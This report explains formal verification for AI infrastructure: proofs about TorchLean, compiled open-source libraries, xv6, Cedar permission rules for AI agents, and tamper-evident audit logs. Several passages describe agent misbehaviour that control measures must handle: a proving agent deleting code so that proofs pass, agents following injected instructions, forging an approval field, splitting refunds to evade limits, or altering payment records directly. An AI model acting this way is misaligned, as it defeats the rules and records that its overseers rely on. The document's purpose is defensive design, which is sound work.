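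The theorem assumes exact real numbers, a graph whose shapes fit together, and a proof for each kind of operation that its derivative rule is correct. TorchLean includes these proofs for operations such as linear layers, convolution, softmax, layer normalisation and basic attention. For ReLU, the proof excludes an input of exactly 0, where the function has no derivative and the program uses a fixed convention. The proofs do not yet cover max pooling, masked attention blocks or the complete GPT-style models built from those blocks. TorchLean can run and train a small GPT-style model, but the gradient theorem does not apply to all of it.

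### Several kinds of numbers

Lean's built-in floating-point numbers run quickly, but the kernel cannot calculate with them or prove anything about them. TorchLean therefore lets the user run or analyse the same graph with different kinds of numbers. The user can choose real numbers for theorems about gradients, or intervals for bounds.

There are two versions of 32-bit arithmetic. One defines every operation bit by bit, including overflow and special values. The other calculates the exact result and then rounds it, which is easier to use in proofs. The developers proved that the two versions agree for basic arithmetic as long as no result overflows or is undefined.

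They did not prove that any chip agrees with either version. The international standard for floating-point arithmetic largely leaves functions such as exp and tanh to software libraries, whose results can differ between systems. A theorem about a network on real hardware has to list as an assumption that the hardware matches the version used in the proof.

Bit-by-bit arithmetic is also extremely slow. In one experiment, the developers searched for inputs at which a small neural controller might violate a stability condition. The search took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long. Seven of ten candidate points suggested a violation in TorchLean, compared with nine in PyTorch.

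### Checking bounds from other tools

TorchLean can calculate interval and CROWN-type bounds itself, or check bounds from a faster external tool. The checker recalculates the bounds for each operation in the graph from those of the operations before it. For the neuron above, it calculates an upper bound of 1.9 on y. It would accept a certificate with an upper bound of 2, which is looser but still true, and reject one with an upper bound of 1.8. The Farkas certificates in an earlier section are different because a checker can confirm them without repeating the verifier's method.

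The developers tried several methods on 30 instances involving networks that recognise handwritten digits:

| Method | Instances proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, in Lean | 0 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN, in Lean | 6 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with adjusted slopes, in Lean | 6 | 14.21 s |
| External α-CROWN, ordinary processor | 13 | 8.39 s |
| External α-CROWN, graphics processor | 13 | 7.67 s |

The external tool proved more than twice as many, but *TorchLean* treats results from the graphics processor as trustworthy only after the Lean checker confirms them.

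The paper describes the results from Lean as "Lean-verified", which is easy to misread as meaning that Lean's kernel accepted a proof of each one. The program that checked these instances is written in Lean, but it used fast floating-point numbers, which are opaque to the kernel. A bug or rounding error in its arithmetic could therefore produce a wrong answer, which a theorem accepted by the kernel would rule out.

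A second experiment used a digit classifier with 64 inputs, ten outputs and no hidden layer, giving it only 650 parameters. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker confirmed that 318 of the correct answers stay correct when each input changes by at most 0.02. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds. The developers say they did not intend to compete with specialised verifiers, and the results are consistent with that.

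### A collection of bugs

TorchLean comes with a "Bug Zoo", a set of small tests for mistakes that let a program run normally while computing the wrong function. The paper describes three of them in some detail.

One mistake involves broadcasting, the automatic stretching of a small tensor to fit a larger one. A classifier should add one bias to each class, but the program may instead add one to each example. If there are ten classes and ten examples in a batch, both versions have the same shape, so shape types alone cannot distinguish them. TorchLean also requires the programmer to write the stretching explicitly, which makes the mistake easier to see.

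Another error occurs in language models, which learn to predict each token from the ones before it. A faulty mask can let the model see the token it is supposed to predict. The loss then looks excellent, but the model has learned to copy and will fail when it has to write new text. TorchLean lets users state as a theorem that later tokens never affect earlier outputs.

The third is numerical. Many loss functions need the logarithm of a sum such as e¹⁰⁰ + e⁹⁹. The result is only about 100.3, but e¹⁰⁰ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so a naive program returns infinity. Subtracting the largest exponent first and adding it back after taking the logarithm avoids the problem. The two formulas are equal for real numbers, so a proof that left out rounding would not distinguish them.

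Other tests in the collection cover padding, wrong token positions and mismatches between a certificate and its network. They show that TorchLean can express these errors, but not how many it would find in a large codebase.

### Graphics processors and other trusted parts

Large networks run on graphics processors, using small programs called kernels (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). TorchLean can call kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, for matrix multiplication, convolution, attention and many other operations. Lean does not inspect this code. The developers assume that each kernel's output matches the formal description of its operation closely enough, and they support this assumption with tests. Whether it holds depends partly on the order in which the kernel adds numbers.

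A reader could easily overestimate TorchLean's proofs. One example is its theorem that FlashAttention, a method of calculating attention in blocks so that the processor moves less data, gives the same result as ordinary attention. The paper's simplified code defines FlashAttention as ordinary attention, so the proof is the single word `rfl`, which means both sides are equal by definition. The theorem is useful for replacing one formula with another inside Lean, but it does not show that the CUDA code divides the work correctly.

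A user also has to trust the outside library Arb for precise bounds on functions such as tanh, and external simulators for any data they supply.

Verified kernels would remove the largest of these assumptions, and *TorchLean* mentions them as a possible next step for important operations. The paper also mentions TensorLib, a verified tensor library for Lean that was still under development, and a 2025 converter that translates neural networks into Rocq and has its own correctness proof. The converter addresses the mismatch between files, but not the code on the graphics processor.

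### Correct gradients and bad models

The one-neuron example also shows that a correct gradient does not guarantee successful training. The paper prints a PyTorch program next to the TorchLean one, with three training examples, (1, 0) with target 2, (0, 1) with target −3, and (1, 1) with target −1. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the TorchLean network cannot reach the two negative targets. Its best possible outputs are 2, 0 and 0, which leave an average squared error of 10/3. For the second example, the weights above give v2 = −0.3 and y = 0. The neuron is off, so backpropagation correctly computes a gradient of exactly 0, and training on this example changes nothing even though the output is wrong by 3.

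The PyTorch program leaves out the ReLU. It can fit all three examples exactly, with W = (2, −3) and b = 0. The two programs therefore train different networks, although the paper presents them as comparable. The gradient theorem holds for both, so it cannot be used to detect the difference.

The theorem takes the network, the data and the loss as given. It would also hold for a language model whose training rewarded deceptive answers, and correct gradients would then make the model better at deception. Verified training code can help developers find out why a model is bad by ruling out incorrect gradients as the cause.

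## Proofs for the ordinary software around a model

Training code is only a small part of the software an AI company depends on. Every request to a chatbot passes through web servers, file parsers and an operating system, and most of these are ordinary programs not written specifically for AI. An attacker who finds a memory error in one of them may be able to copy a model's weights or change its training data. Proving such programs correct used to be too expensive in most cases, but AI systems can now write the proofs.

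The largest project of this kind is a collaboration between Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 test programs and show that, under certain conditions, none of them can crash. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

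### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzz test is a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to a library, for example as an image to decode. Many open-source projects already maintain such tests for OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service.

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how Anthropic and Theorem turn these tests into theorems. Their tools compile the library and the test into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. They combine this program with formal descriptions of the processor and of a Linux process, and generate a theorem of this form:

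> The program ends normally for every input shorter than 64 MB, every memory layout and every response that the formal description of Linux allows.

Nobody writes the specification by hand. Claude searches for a proof, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

A program that reads past the end of a buffer often keeps running with whatever data is there, so a program that never crashes can still have memory errors. The tools therefore compile C and C++ libraries with sanitizers, which add checks that stop the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. Most memory errors then cause crashes, which the theorem rules out. Sanitizers can miss errors such as an overflow from one field of a record into the next, and the theorem probably doesn't cover those.

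Some fuzz tests check for more than memory errors. A test for a compression library may compress the input, decompress it, and crash on purpose if the result differs from the original. Proving that this test never crashes also proves that decompression restores the original data, at least with the settings the test uses.

The theorem is about compiled code because that is what the processor runs. If the compiler introduces an error, the proof will fail, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But compiled code is long and detailed. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

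RISC-V also makes the proofs easier than they would be on x86, the design in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) compares two versions of `strcmp`, a standard function that compares two pieces of text. The version in musl, the small C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps on RISC-V. The version in glibc, a more common library, has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on Leip's x86 machine.

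### When a proof gets stuck

Lim and colleagues give an example of a library that lets a program read a file in pieces. In the simplified version below, `cap` is the length of the file, `pos` is how far the program has read, and `len` is the number of bytes it wants next:

```
if pos >= cap: return 0
if len > cap:  len = cap
copy len bytes, starting at pos
pos = pos + len
```

The copy is safe only if `pos + len` is at most `cap`. On the first read `pos` is 0, so the second line guarantees this. On the second read the proof cannot be completed, because the second line guarantees only that `len` is at most `cap`. If the file has 64 bytes and the program requests 40 bytes twice, the second read runs from position 40 to position 80, which is 16 bytes past the end. The second line should have compared `len` with `cap - pos`.

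A proof can also get stuck because the agent has not yet found the right argument. If there is a real bug, Claude changes the library, the tools generate a new theorem about the changed program, and Claude proves that one instead. An agent could cheat by deleting most of the program, since a program that does nothing never crashes, so the developers penalise changes, give credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and log every change for an audit. The final theorem is about the repaired library, so it does not apply to the version people already have installed.

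This process uncovered hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some of the others occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach.

The bug in the example would have survived, however, if the fuzz test had read from the file only once. Lim and colleagues use such a test, which opens the file, reads up to 64 bytes and closes it. The theorem about this test is true, but any program that reads the file in two pieces can still trigger the bug. Their example is an illustration, so we can't infer from it how many of the 123 libraries have bugs like this. But the problem is likely to be common, because fuzz tests typically call a library's functions in one fixed order.

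Lim and colleagues propose tests in which the input bytes determine which of a library's functions to call, in what order and with what values. The test skips any call that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a file that is already closed. A proof about such a test would cover every program that follows the rules. They have published such tests for 29 libraries as challenges for AI provers. These tests are harder to prove safe because the sequence of calls can be arbitrarily long and each call can depend on all the earlier ones.

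### What the no-crash theorems leave out

Each condition of the theorem excludes some situations that matter in practice:

| Condition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The input is shorter than 64 MB | Larger files; the weights of a model with a billion 16-bit parameters take up about 2,000 MB |
| The program has a single thread | Errors that occur when several threads use the same data at once, as they do in many servers |
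| The program is statically linked, so all its code is in one file | Programs that load shared libraries when they start, possibly in different versions |
| Linux and the processor behave as their formal descriptions state | Bugs in the real operating system and faults in real hardware |

The size limit is the easiest condition to change, because it requires regenerating the theorem with a higher limit and repeating the proof. Changing the other conditions requires new formal descriptions.

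Anthropic acknowledges that most people use these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with shared libraries and glibc. The compiler produces different instructions for those processors, so the theorems do not apply to the resulting programs. The theorems are still good evidence that the C code is correct on those processors, because a mistake in it would usually affect every processor. They are weaker evidence about glibc's hand-written x86 routines, which the RISC-V programs don't contain.

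The security company Zellic and its partner V12 began working on x86 in mid-September 2026. Six weeks later, Leip announced a proof about complete runs of a small x86 program that includes glibc. The proof covers only one thread and one statically linked file. It assumes a particular processor and assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory. It does not rule out a crash before the program's main part begins.

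### A small operating system with a fuller specification

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved a more informative theorem about xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. The theorem describes what may appear on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, the only possible output is `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages.

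Almost any serious bug in the operating system could break this seemingly trivial guarantee. For example, if the operating system assigned the same piece of memory to two programs, one could overwrite the text that the other was about to print. The computer in the theorem has eight processor cores working at once, and devices can interrupt them at any moment. The theorem also covers power failures. If the user saves the word "again" in a file and then restarts the computer, a command that searches the file for the letter "a" must print "again" or report an error.

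Users can run an unverified program in a restricted mode called a sandbox. The program may print anything, but it cannot damage the operating system, and the computer behaves as specified after the next restart. The theorem does not cover the output if the user overwrites the program that reads commands.

The theorem restricts what xv6 may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a computer that never printed would satisfy it. The no-crash theorems are stronger in this respect because they require the program to finish. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that running xv6 shows that it does print. They also did not prove that one program cannot read another's data, which would be a serious omission for a company that wants to protect a model's weights. seL4, the verified operating-system core from the first section, does have such a proof.

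xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and its proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, as well as one in the official formal description of RISC-V on which the proof relies. Claude Code helped write the proofs and some of the intermediate specifications. The researchers designed the overall method, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

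The work on seL4 took 20 person-years and covered about 8,700 lines of C. If Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on xv6 every day, they spent about seven person-months in total. This comparison exaggerates the difference in effort because seL4's proofs cover more, but the difference is still very large.

### Where the proof of lean-zip ended

As mentioned in the first section, AI agents wrote and verified the compression program lean-zip in Lean. The bugs that another agent found in and around it show how an attack can succeed without contradicting any theorem.

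In the test described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the author deleted the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the attacking agent, would not learn that the program was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand.

lean-zip's main theorem concerns only data that is already in memory. To open a ZIP archive, lean-zip first has to read a header that gives the length of the compressed data. The unverified code that does this asks Lean's runtime for as much memory as the header indicates, without checking the size of the actual file.

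The header of a 156-byte file can therefore list contents of several billion gigabytes, in which case the program runs out of memory and crashes. The result is worse if the header gives the largest possible length, 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, because the addition in the runtime then wraps round, as the first section described. The runtime reserves only about 23 bytes but reads data from the file into them with practically no limit, so the data can overwrite other parts of memory.

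The ordinary `unzip` program compares the header with the size of the file, a check that would have prevented both problems. But the overflow in the runtime could still have affected other Lean programs, because every version of Lean 4 up to then had it.

Trying to prove a theorem about the compiled program might have revealed both bugs. The compiled program includes the runtime, so an attempt to prove that lean-zip never crashes on any ZIP file would have failed at the addition. But such a theorem would not have shown that lean-zip decompresses files correctly.

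Researchers can also prove that existing software meets a fuller specification. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that Linux's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its format.

The test of lean-zip was also a success for verification, because compression software has a long history of memory errors and Claude found none in the verified code.

### Cheap proofs and scarce specifications

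Kleppmann (2025) forecast in *Prediction* that AI would make formal verification common. A language model may produce many wrong proofs, but they do little harm because the proof checker rejects them and the model can try again. The forecast has held up well. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes an earlier project in which AI produced 1,276 verified translations of code, and estimates that the verification alone would have taken people 2.5 years of work. *RAIN* (2026) presents an agent specialised in Rocq that proved over 90% of the theorems in a recent collection, at a much lower cost than general programming agents.

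Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Writing it took about six billion output tokens. Lim and colleagues list lower token costs as one of the improvements that proofs about ordinary software still need.

Deciding what to prove is still difficult even when proofs take little effort to produce. Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of this difficulty by choosing freedom from crashes, a property people want in almost any program. Most other properties depend on what the program is for. For example, nobody can prove that "only authorised staff can download the weights" until someone has defined who is authorised, what counts as a download and which programs could carry one out.

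*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that specifications and formal descriptions are now the bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification and have an interest in this conclusion, but their examples are convincing. For example, before proving anything about a queue that several threads share, one has to decide whether it must preserve the order of its entries, whether it may run out of memory, and which operations other threads can interrupt.

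AI can help with these decisions, but less reliably than with proofs. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which AI systems wrote formal descriptions of real software. Nearly all the descriptions were grammatically valid, but they scored only about 46% on how well they matched the software. When the benchmark's developers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a distributed database, it essentially reproduced a research paper's description of the underlying algorithm. That description passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code.

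Testing can reduce this risk. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) used AI agents to copy 4,071 functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean. The agents compared each copy with the real function on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the result. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

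The theorems in that project are about the copies, which only the tests and reviews connect to Python itself. The theorems of Anthropic and Theorem are about the compiled program, so they don't have this gap. But the copies make it easier to state what each function should do, which a theorem about crashes does not cover.

### What verified software protects

*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* lists the systems used to train, evaluate and run models among its candidates for verification. Suppose the program that decodes images uploaded to a chatbot has a buffer overflow. A carefully constructed image might let a user run their own code on the server and copy the weights. A proof that the decoder never accesses memory incorrectly would rule out this attack, provided the server runs the verified version and the theorem's assumptions hold. Similar bugs in a training pipeline could let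 an attacker alter the data or the recorded test results.

Many thefts would not require a memory error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines logic bugs, in which software breaks an unstated rule about how it should work. Automated tools often miss these bugs because nothing crashes. A server could satisfy a no-crash theorem and still send the weights to anyone who requests the right file. The theorem also doesn't protect against a stolen password or a dishonest employee.

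None of these proofs restrict what the model writes. The server handles a reply as a string of bytes, and a useful theorem has to guarantee that the server can deliver any such string safely, whether or not its content is harmful.

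## Proofs about permission rules for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can call tools, which are programs that act on its behalf, for example by sending an email or issuing a refund. An agent can do harm even if all the software around it works perfectly. One safeguard is a separate program between the agent and its tools that checks every call against a list of rules. The rules are short and precise, so people can prove theorems about them, and these theorems hold whatever the model writes.

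Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for such rules. Amazon developed it to control what people can do in ordinary applications, and has since applied it to agents. A request in Cedar names who wants to act (the principal), what they want to do (the action) and what they want to do it to (the resource). It can also include details such as an amount of money (the context). These two rules are for an agent that handles refunds:

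```
permit (principal == Agent::"support", action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 100 && !context.managerApproved };
```

The permit rule lets the agent refund up to 500 dollars. The forbid rule blocks any refund above 100 dollars that a manager has not approved.

### Two theorems about every rule set

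Cedar's developers wrote a formal description of the language in Lean and proved several theorems about it, as Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) report in *How We Built Cedar*. Two of these theorems concern the final decision. They hold for every set of rules C, every request r and all stored data d about users and resources:

The decision is "deny" if r and d satisfy at least one forbid rule in C or if they satisfy no permit rule in C.

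One forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules, and an empty rule set blocks every request. The proofs are easy because the Lean description allows a request only if the list of satisfied forbid rules is empty and the list of satisfied permit rules is not. The theorems are still useful, because somebody who adds a forbid rule does not have to read the other rules to know that none of them can override it.

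Most of the work went into a theorem about the validator, an optional tool that checks rules against a schema. The schema lists the fields in each kind of request and the type of value each field holds. If the validator accepts a rule, evaluating that rule on data that fit the schema never causes a type error, such as comparing a number with a name. Lean's *Test "cedar"* lists at least six proof checkers that accept Cedar's proofs.

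Type errors matter because Cedar ignores any rule whose evaluation fails, according to the Cedar documentation. Suppose a request for a 300-dollar refund leaves out the field `managerApproved`. Evaluation of the forbid rule fails because the field is missing, so Cedar ignores that rule and the permit rule allows the refund. The theorem about forbid rules still holds, because the request never satisfied the forbid rule. The validator offers some protection by rejecting rules that read an optional field without first checking that it is present.

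### The program that makes the decisions

The theorems are about the Lean description, which has about 1,700 lines, but the program in production is written in Rust and has about 15,700. Nobody has proved that the two always agree. Instead, the developers generate random rules, data and requests, run both programs on them and compare the results. In 2024 they ran each test for six hours a day, generating millions of inputs for most tests. By 2026 they were running about 100 million tests a night, according to a summary by AI Engineer (2026) of a talk by Varun Pant of Amazon Web Services (AWS).

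Disselkoen and colleagues found four bugs in the validator while working on the proofs. One could make the validator run forever, and random testing had missed it because the inputs that triggered it were so unlikely. Testing found another 21 bugs in various parts of Cedar. Six were differences in how the Rust program and the Lean description evaluated a request. For example, the Rust program accepted internet addresses written with octal numbers, which the Lean description rejected. In another case the Lean description was wrong, so comparing the two also tests whether the theorems are about the intended language.

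The developers also list nine bugs that testing missed. In the most worrying one, the Rust program implemented the operator `in` incorrectly. Rules use this operator to check whether a user belongs to a group, so a mistake could give the wrong users access even though every theorem about the Lean description was true. The developers have fixed all nine bugs.

They could have avoided the gap by running the Lean version, which was slightly faster in tests. They decided against it because few programmers know Lean and the C code it generates is hard to debug. AWS took a different approach with the engine that checks its cloud customers' own permission rules. According to *Formally verified cloud scale authorization*, developers wrote a new engine in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and translated it automatically into readable Java. They still compared its behaviour with 10¹⁵ samples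 from real use before deploying it.

### Proving a claim about the refund rules

The two theorems above hold for every rule set, including bad ones. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, can automatically prove claims about one particular rule set, such as "No refund above 100 dollars without a manager's approval." Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that they kept the language simple enough to translate its rules into formulas that a solver can always settle in principle.

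Let a be the amount and m the statement that a manager has approved the refund. The two rules allow the agent's request exactly when

> a ≤ 500 and not (a > 100 and not m).

A request that breaks the claim would also have to satisfy

> a > 100 and not m.

The rules exclude this combination, so no values satisfy both formulas. The solver reports that no such request exists, which proves the claim for every amount.

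Now suppose somebody forgets the forbid rule. The remaining conditions are a ≤ 500, a > 100 and not m, and the solver can easily satisfy them. The analysis then turns the solution into a complete request, such as this one:

```
principal: Agent::"support"
action:    Action::"refund"
resource:  Order::"1"
context:   amount = 101, managerApproved = false
```

The permit rule allows this request, so the claim is false. Testing only refunds of 50 and 600 dollars would not have revealed the missing rule, because Cedar gives the same answers for both amounts with or without it.

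The translation uses 64-bit whole numbers, as Cedar itself does, so it avoids the mismatch that undermined the binary-search theorem in the first section. But a mistake elsewhere in the translation could still make the solver prove the wrong thing. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) therefore describes a version of the translation written and proved correct in Lean. Writing it took 158 hours, and proving it correct took another 505. Building and verifying five analyses on top of it then took only one working day.

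One of the five determines whether two rule sets ever allow the same request. To prove the refund claim, one can write a second rule set that permits only unapproved refunds above 100 dollars, and check that it and the real rules never allow the same request. Torlak's theorems guarantee that the analysis misses no counterexample and that every counterexample it reports is real, as long as the solver is correct. The analysis does not require the solver to produce a certificate, so a bug in the solver could still lead to a false "proof".

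These analyses are fast enough for everyday use. On eight example applications, the solver typically needed less than 40 milliseconds per question. The tool found possible mistakes in three of them. The results assume that requests fit the schema, so they would not reveal the problem with the missing `managerApproved` field if the schema requires that field.

### Rules for tool calls

AWS previewed Cedar rules for agents in December 2025 in AgentCore, its platform for running agents, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release in March. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call and blocks it unless the rules allow it. The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always block.

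AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as untrusted, because it can make mistakes or follow malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads. The approach is attractive mainly because it doesn't require verifying a language model with billions of parameters. The gateway would block the same calls from any model.

Companies can describe their rules in English and have a language model translate them into Cedar. The validator then checks the translated rules against a schema generated from the list of tools, and a solver checks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contain contradictions. When a company attaches rules to a gateway, a further analysis checks for conflicts among the rules.

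The solver can also compare old and new versions of a rule set. In one of AWS's examples, a rule gives bulk discounts except on limited editions. Somebody then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The analysis reports that the new rules are more permissive, even though the added condition makes them look stricter. An order of 73 limited-edition items, for example, now qualifies for the discount.

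These checks cannot establish that a rule matches the English description. If the language model wrote 5,000 instead of 500, the rule would still be consistent and pass. AWS's own documentation contains a small mismatch of this kind. *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule it prints requires the amount to be less than 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A solver could find that request immediately, but only if somebody had also written the intended rule in Cedar.

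On 1 December 2026, AWS announced another control of this kind, Greenlight, a service in preview that keeps agents within limits a company defines, according to Faisal (2026) in *AWS re:Invent*.

A rule is only as reliable as the information in the request. In the discount example that AWS uses to introduce Cedar, the customer's status comes from a signed login token that the model cannot change, but the model itself supplies the order quantity and product types. The rule can restrict which values the model may enter, but it can't ensure that they are true. If `managerApproved` were an ordinary input to the refund tool, the agent could set it to "true" without asking a manager, and the gateway would then allow a 400-dollar refund. The solver's proof would still be valid, because it covers only how the rule treats the field's value, not whether a manager approved the refund.

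### Evidence the agent cannot write itself

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, June 2026) proposes a way to deal with this problem. An agent could plan freely but would have no power to carry out certain high-risk actions. For those, it would have to collect evidence from independent sources. The idea comes from institutions such as medicine, where nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a valid licence and a check for dangerous interactions.

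For a large refund, the procedure would work like this:

1. The agent tells a central program, the hub, which refund it wants to make. The hub replies with a random identifier and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent asks the company's approval system for a statement that a manager has approved the refund. The system signs the statement, which includes the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signature, the identifier and the expiry time, and then applies Cedar rules to the signed facts.
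4. If the rules allow the refund, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It also records the decision in a tamper-evident log.

The agent cannot forge an approval because it does not have the approval system's signing key. The identifier also prevents it from reusing an approval for a different refund. In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent tries to release new software, and the evidence comes from separate systems for testing, code review and security scanning. The rule requires, among other things, that the tests passed and at least two people approved the code. If the evidence depends on a calculation, the agent can supply a proof that it ran the approved code correctly.

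This is a clear improvement on a field the model fills in. It also makes each action slower and more expensive, so it suits software releases better than routine lookups. The paper has a prototype and worked examples but no experiments with agents, so it gives little indication of how often the procedure would prevent harm in practice.

A signature shows who made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. A manager might approve every request without reading it, or somebody might steal the approval system's key. The facts can also change between the check and the action, which is why the statements expire. The company still has to decide which actions need evidence and what the rules should be.

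### Other ways to the same result

An agent can also get around a rule without giving any false information. It could make five 100-dollar refunds on the same order, each of which complies with the rules, and the customer would receive 500 dollars without a manager's approval. The theorem covers requests one at a time, and Cedar does not keep a record of earlier ones. The company could add a field for the total already refunded and limit the total instead, but a trusted program would have to keep that field up to date.

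The agent may also have tools that have much the same effect as a refund, such as one that issues store credit or gives a 100% discount. A rule about refunds does not apply to them unless somebody anticipated the problem. AgentCore's rules also cover only calls that go through its gateway. If the agent can run commands on the company's server, it might be able to change the payment records directly.

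Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that requiring evidence does not stop an agent from dividing a harmful plan into steps that are each legitimate, and suggests having people review unusual patterns. Salfeld-Nebgen compares such an agent to a doctor who follows every procedure but prescribes a drug for an illegitimate purpose.

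## Audit logs that reveal tampering

Permission rules control what an agent may do. If something goes wrong, investigators also need to know what the agent did, which rules were in force and who approved the action. Companies keep governance records for this purpose, but they may have a motive to change them after an accident, so regulators and customers need a way to detect changes.

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Examples of such systems in the Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs or scores credit applicants. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the logs must at least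 record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Zhang (2026) notes in *Right to History* that logs must be kept for at least six months.

EU legislators postponed these duties in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products.

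Article 12 does not mention tampering. A text file that the company can edit at any time would seem to satisfy its wording.

### Hash chains

The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns data of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint, called a hash, and changing a single letter of the input gives a completely different hash. Two different inputs with the same hash are called a collision. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but finding one for SHA-256 by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

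In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

> ℓ₀ = 0, ℓⱼ = H(ℓⱼ₋₁, eⱼ)

The final hash therefore depends on every entry. If somebody changes entry 3 in a log of 1,000 entries, every hash from the third onwards changes.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library that uses such a chain to record how an AI-assisted workflow reached a conclusion. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds. In 2,000 random trials, Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries, and the check detected every change.

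As Nakrani points out, these results follow from the construction. They do not cover a more capable attacker who controls the file and can change an entry, then recompute all the later hashes to produce a valid chain. Deleting the last few entries is even easier, because the remaining entries already form a valid chain. An inspector can detect either change only with a copy of the earlier final hash that the attacker could not replace.

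A hash chain is also slow to check. Somebody who has only the final hash and wants to confirm one old entry has to process every entry after it.

### A Merkle tree with four entries

A Merkle tree solves this problem by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. For a log with entries e1 to e4:

```
h1 = H(e1)    h2 = H(e2)    h3 = H(e3)    h4 = H(e4)
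a  = H(h1, h2)              b  = H(h3, h4)
root = H(a, b)
```

The company signs the root together with the number of entries and the time, then gives the signed record to an inspector. The signature prevents the company from later denying that it issued this root.

To prove that e3 is in the log, the company sends the inspector e3 and the hashes h4 and a. The inspector calculates h3 from e3, then b from h3 and h4, then the root from a and b. If the result matches the signed root, the inspector accepts the entry without seeing the other three entries.

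Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to such a proof. For a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Zhang measured 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

A different proof shows that a longer log extends a shorter one. Suppose the company adds e5 and e6. The new root is

> new root = H(root, c), where c = H(h5, h6).

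The proof is the single hash c. The inspector combines it with the old signed root and compares the result with the new root. If the company had also changed e2, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to the old root. The company would then need a false value of c that still produced the new root when combined with the old one, which would be a collision.

The proof is longer if the old log does not fill a complete tree. With three entries, the old root was H(a, h3). To show that the four-entry log extends the old one, the company sends a, h3 and h4, and the inspector can rebuild both roots from these.

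Standard logs put a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Without these markers, a log with two entries, one consisting of h1 and h2 and the other of h3 and h4, would have the same root as the log above. Some designs fill an incomplete level by repeating its last hash. The logs e1, e2, e3 and e1, e2, e3, e3 then have the same root, so the signed statement must include the number of entries.

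### The theorem and its assumption

Let L be a log with root R and a known number of entries. The theorem about inclusion is:

> If an inspector who holds R accepts e as entry i, then either e is entry i of L, or the proof and the log together contain a collision.

We can prove this by starting at the root and working down. In the example, the inspector computed R by hashing two values, as the company did when it built the tree. If the two pairs of values differ, they are a collision. If they are the same, the inspector's b equals the real b, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the entry. A similar argument shows that a company that passes the extension check has either kept all the old entries or found a collision.

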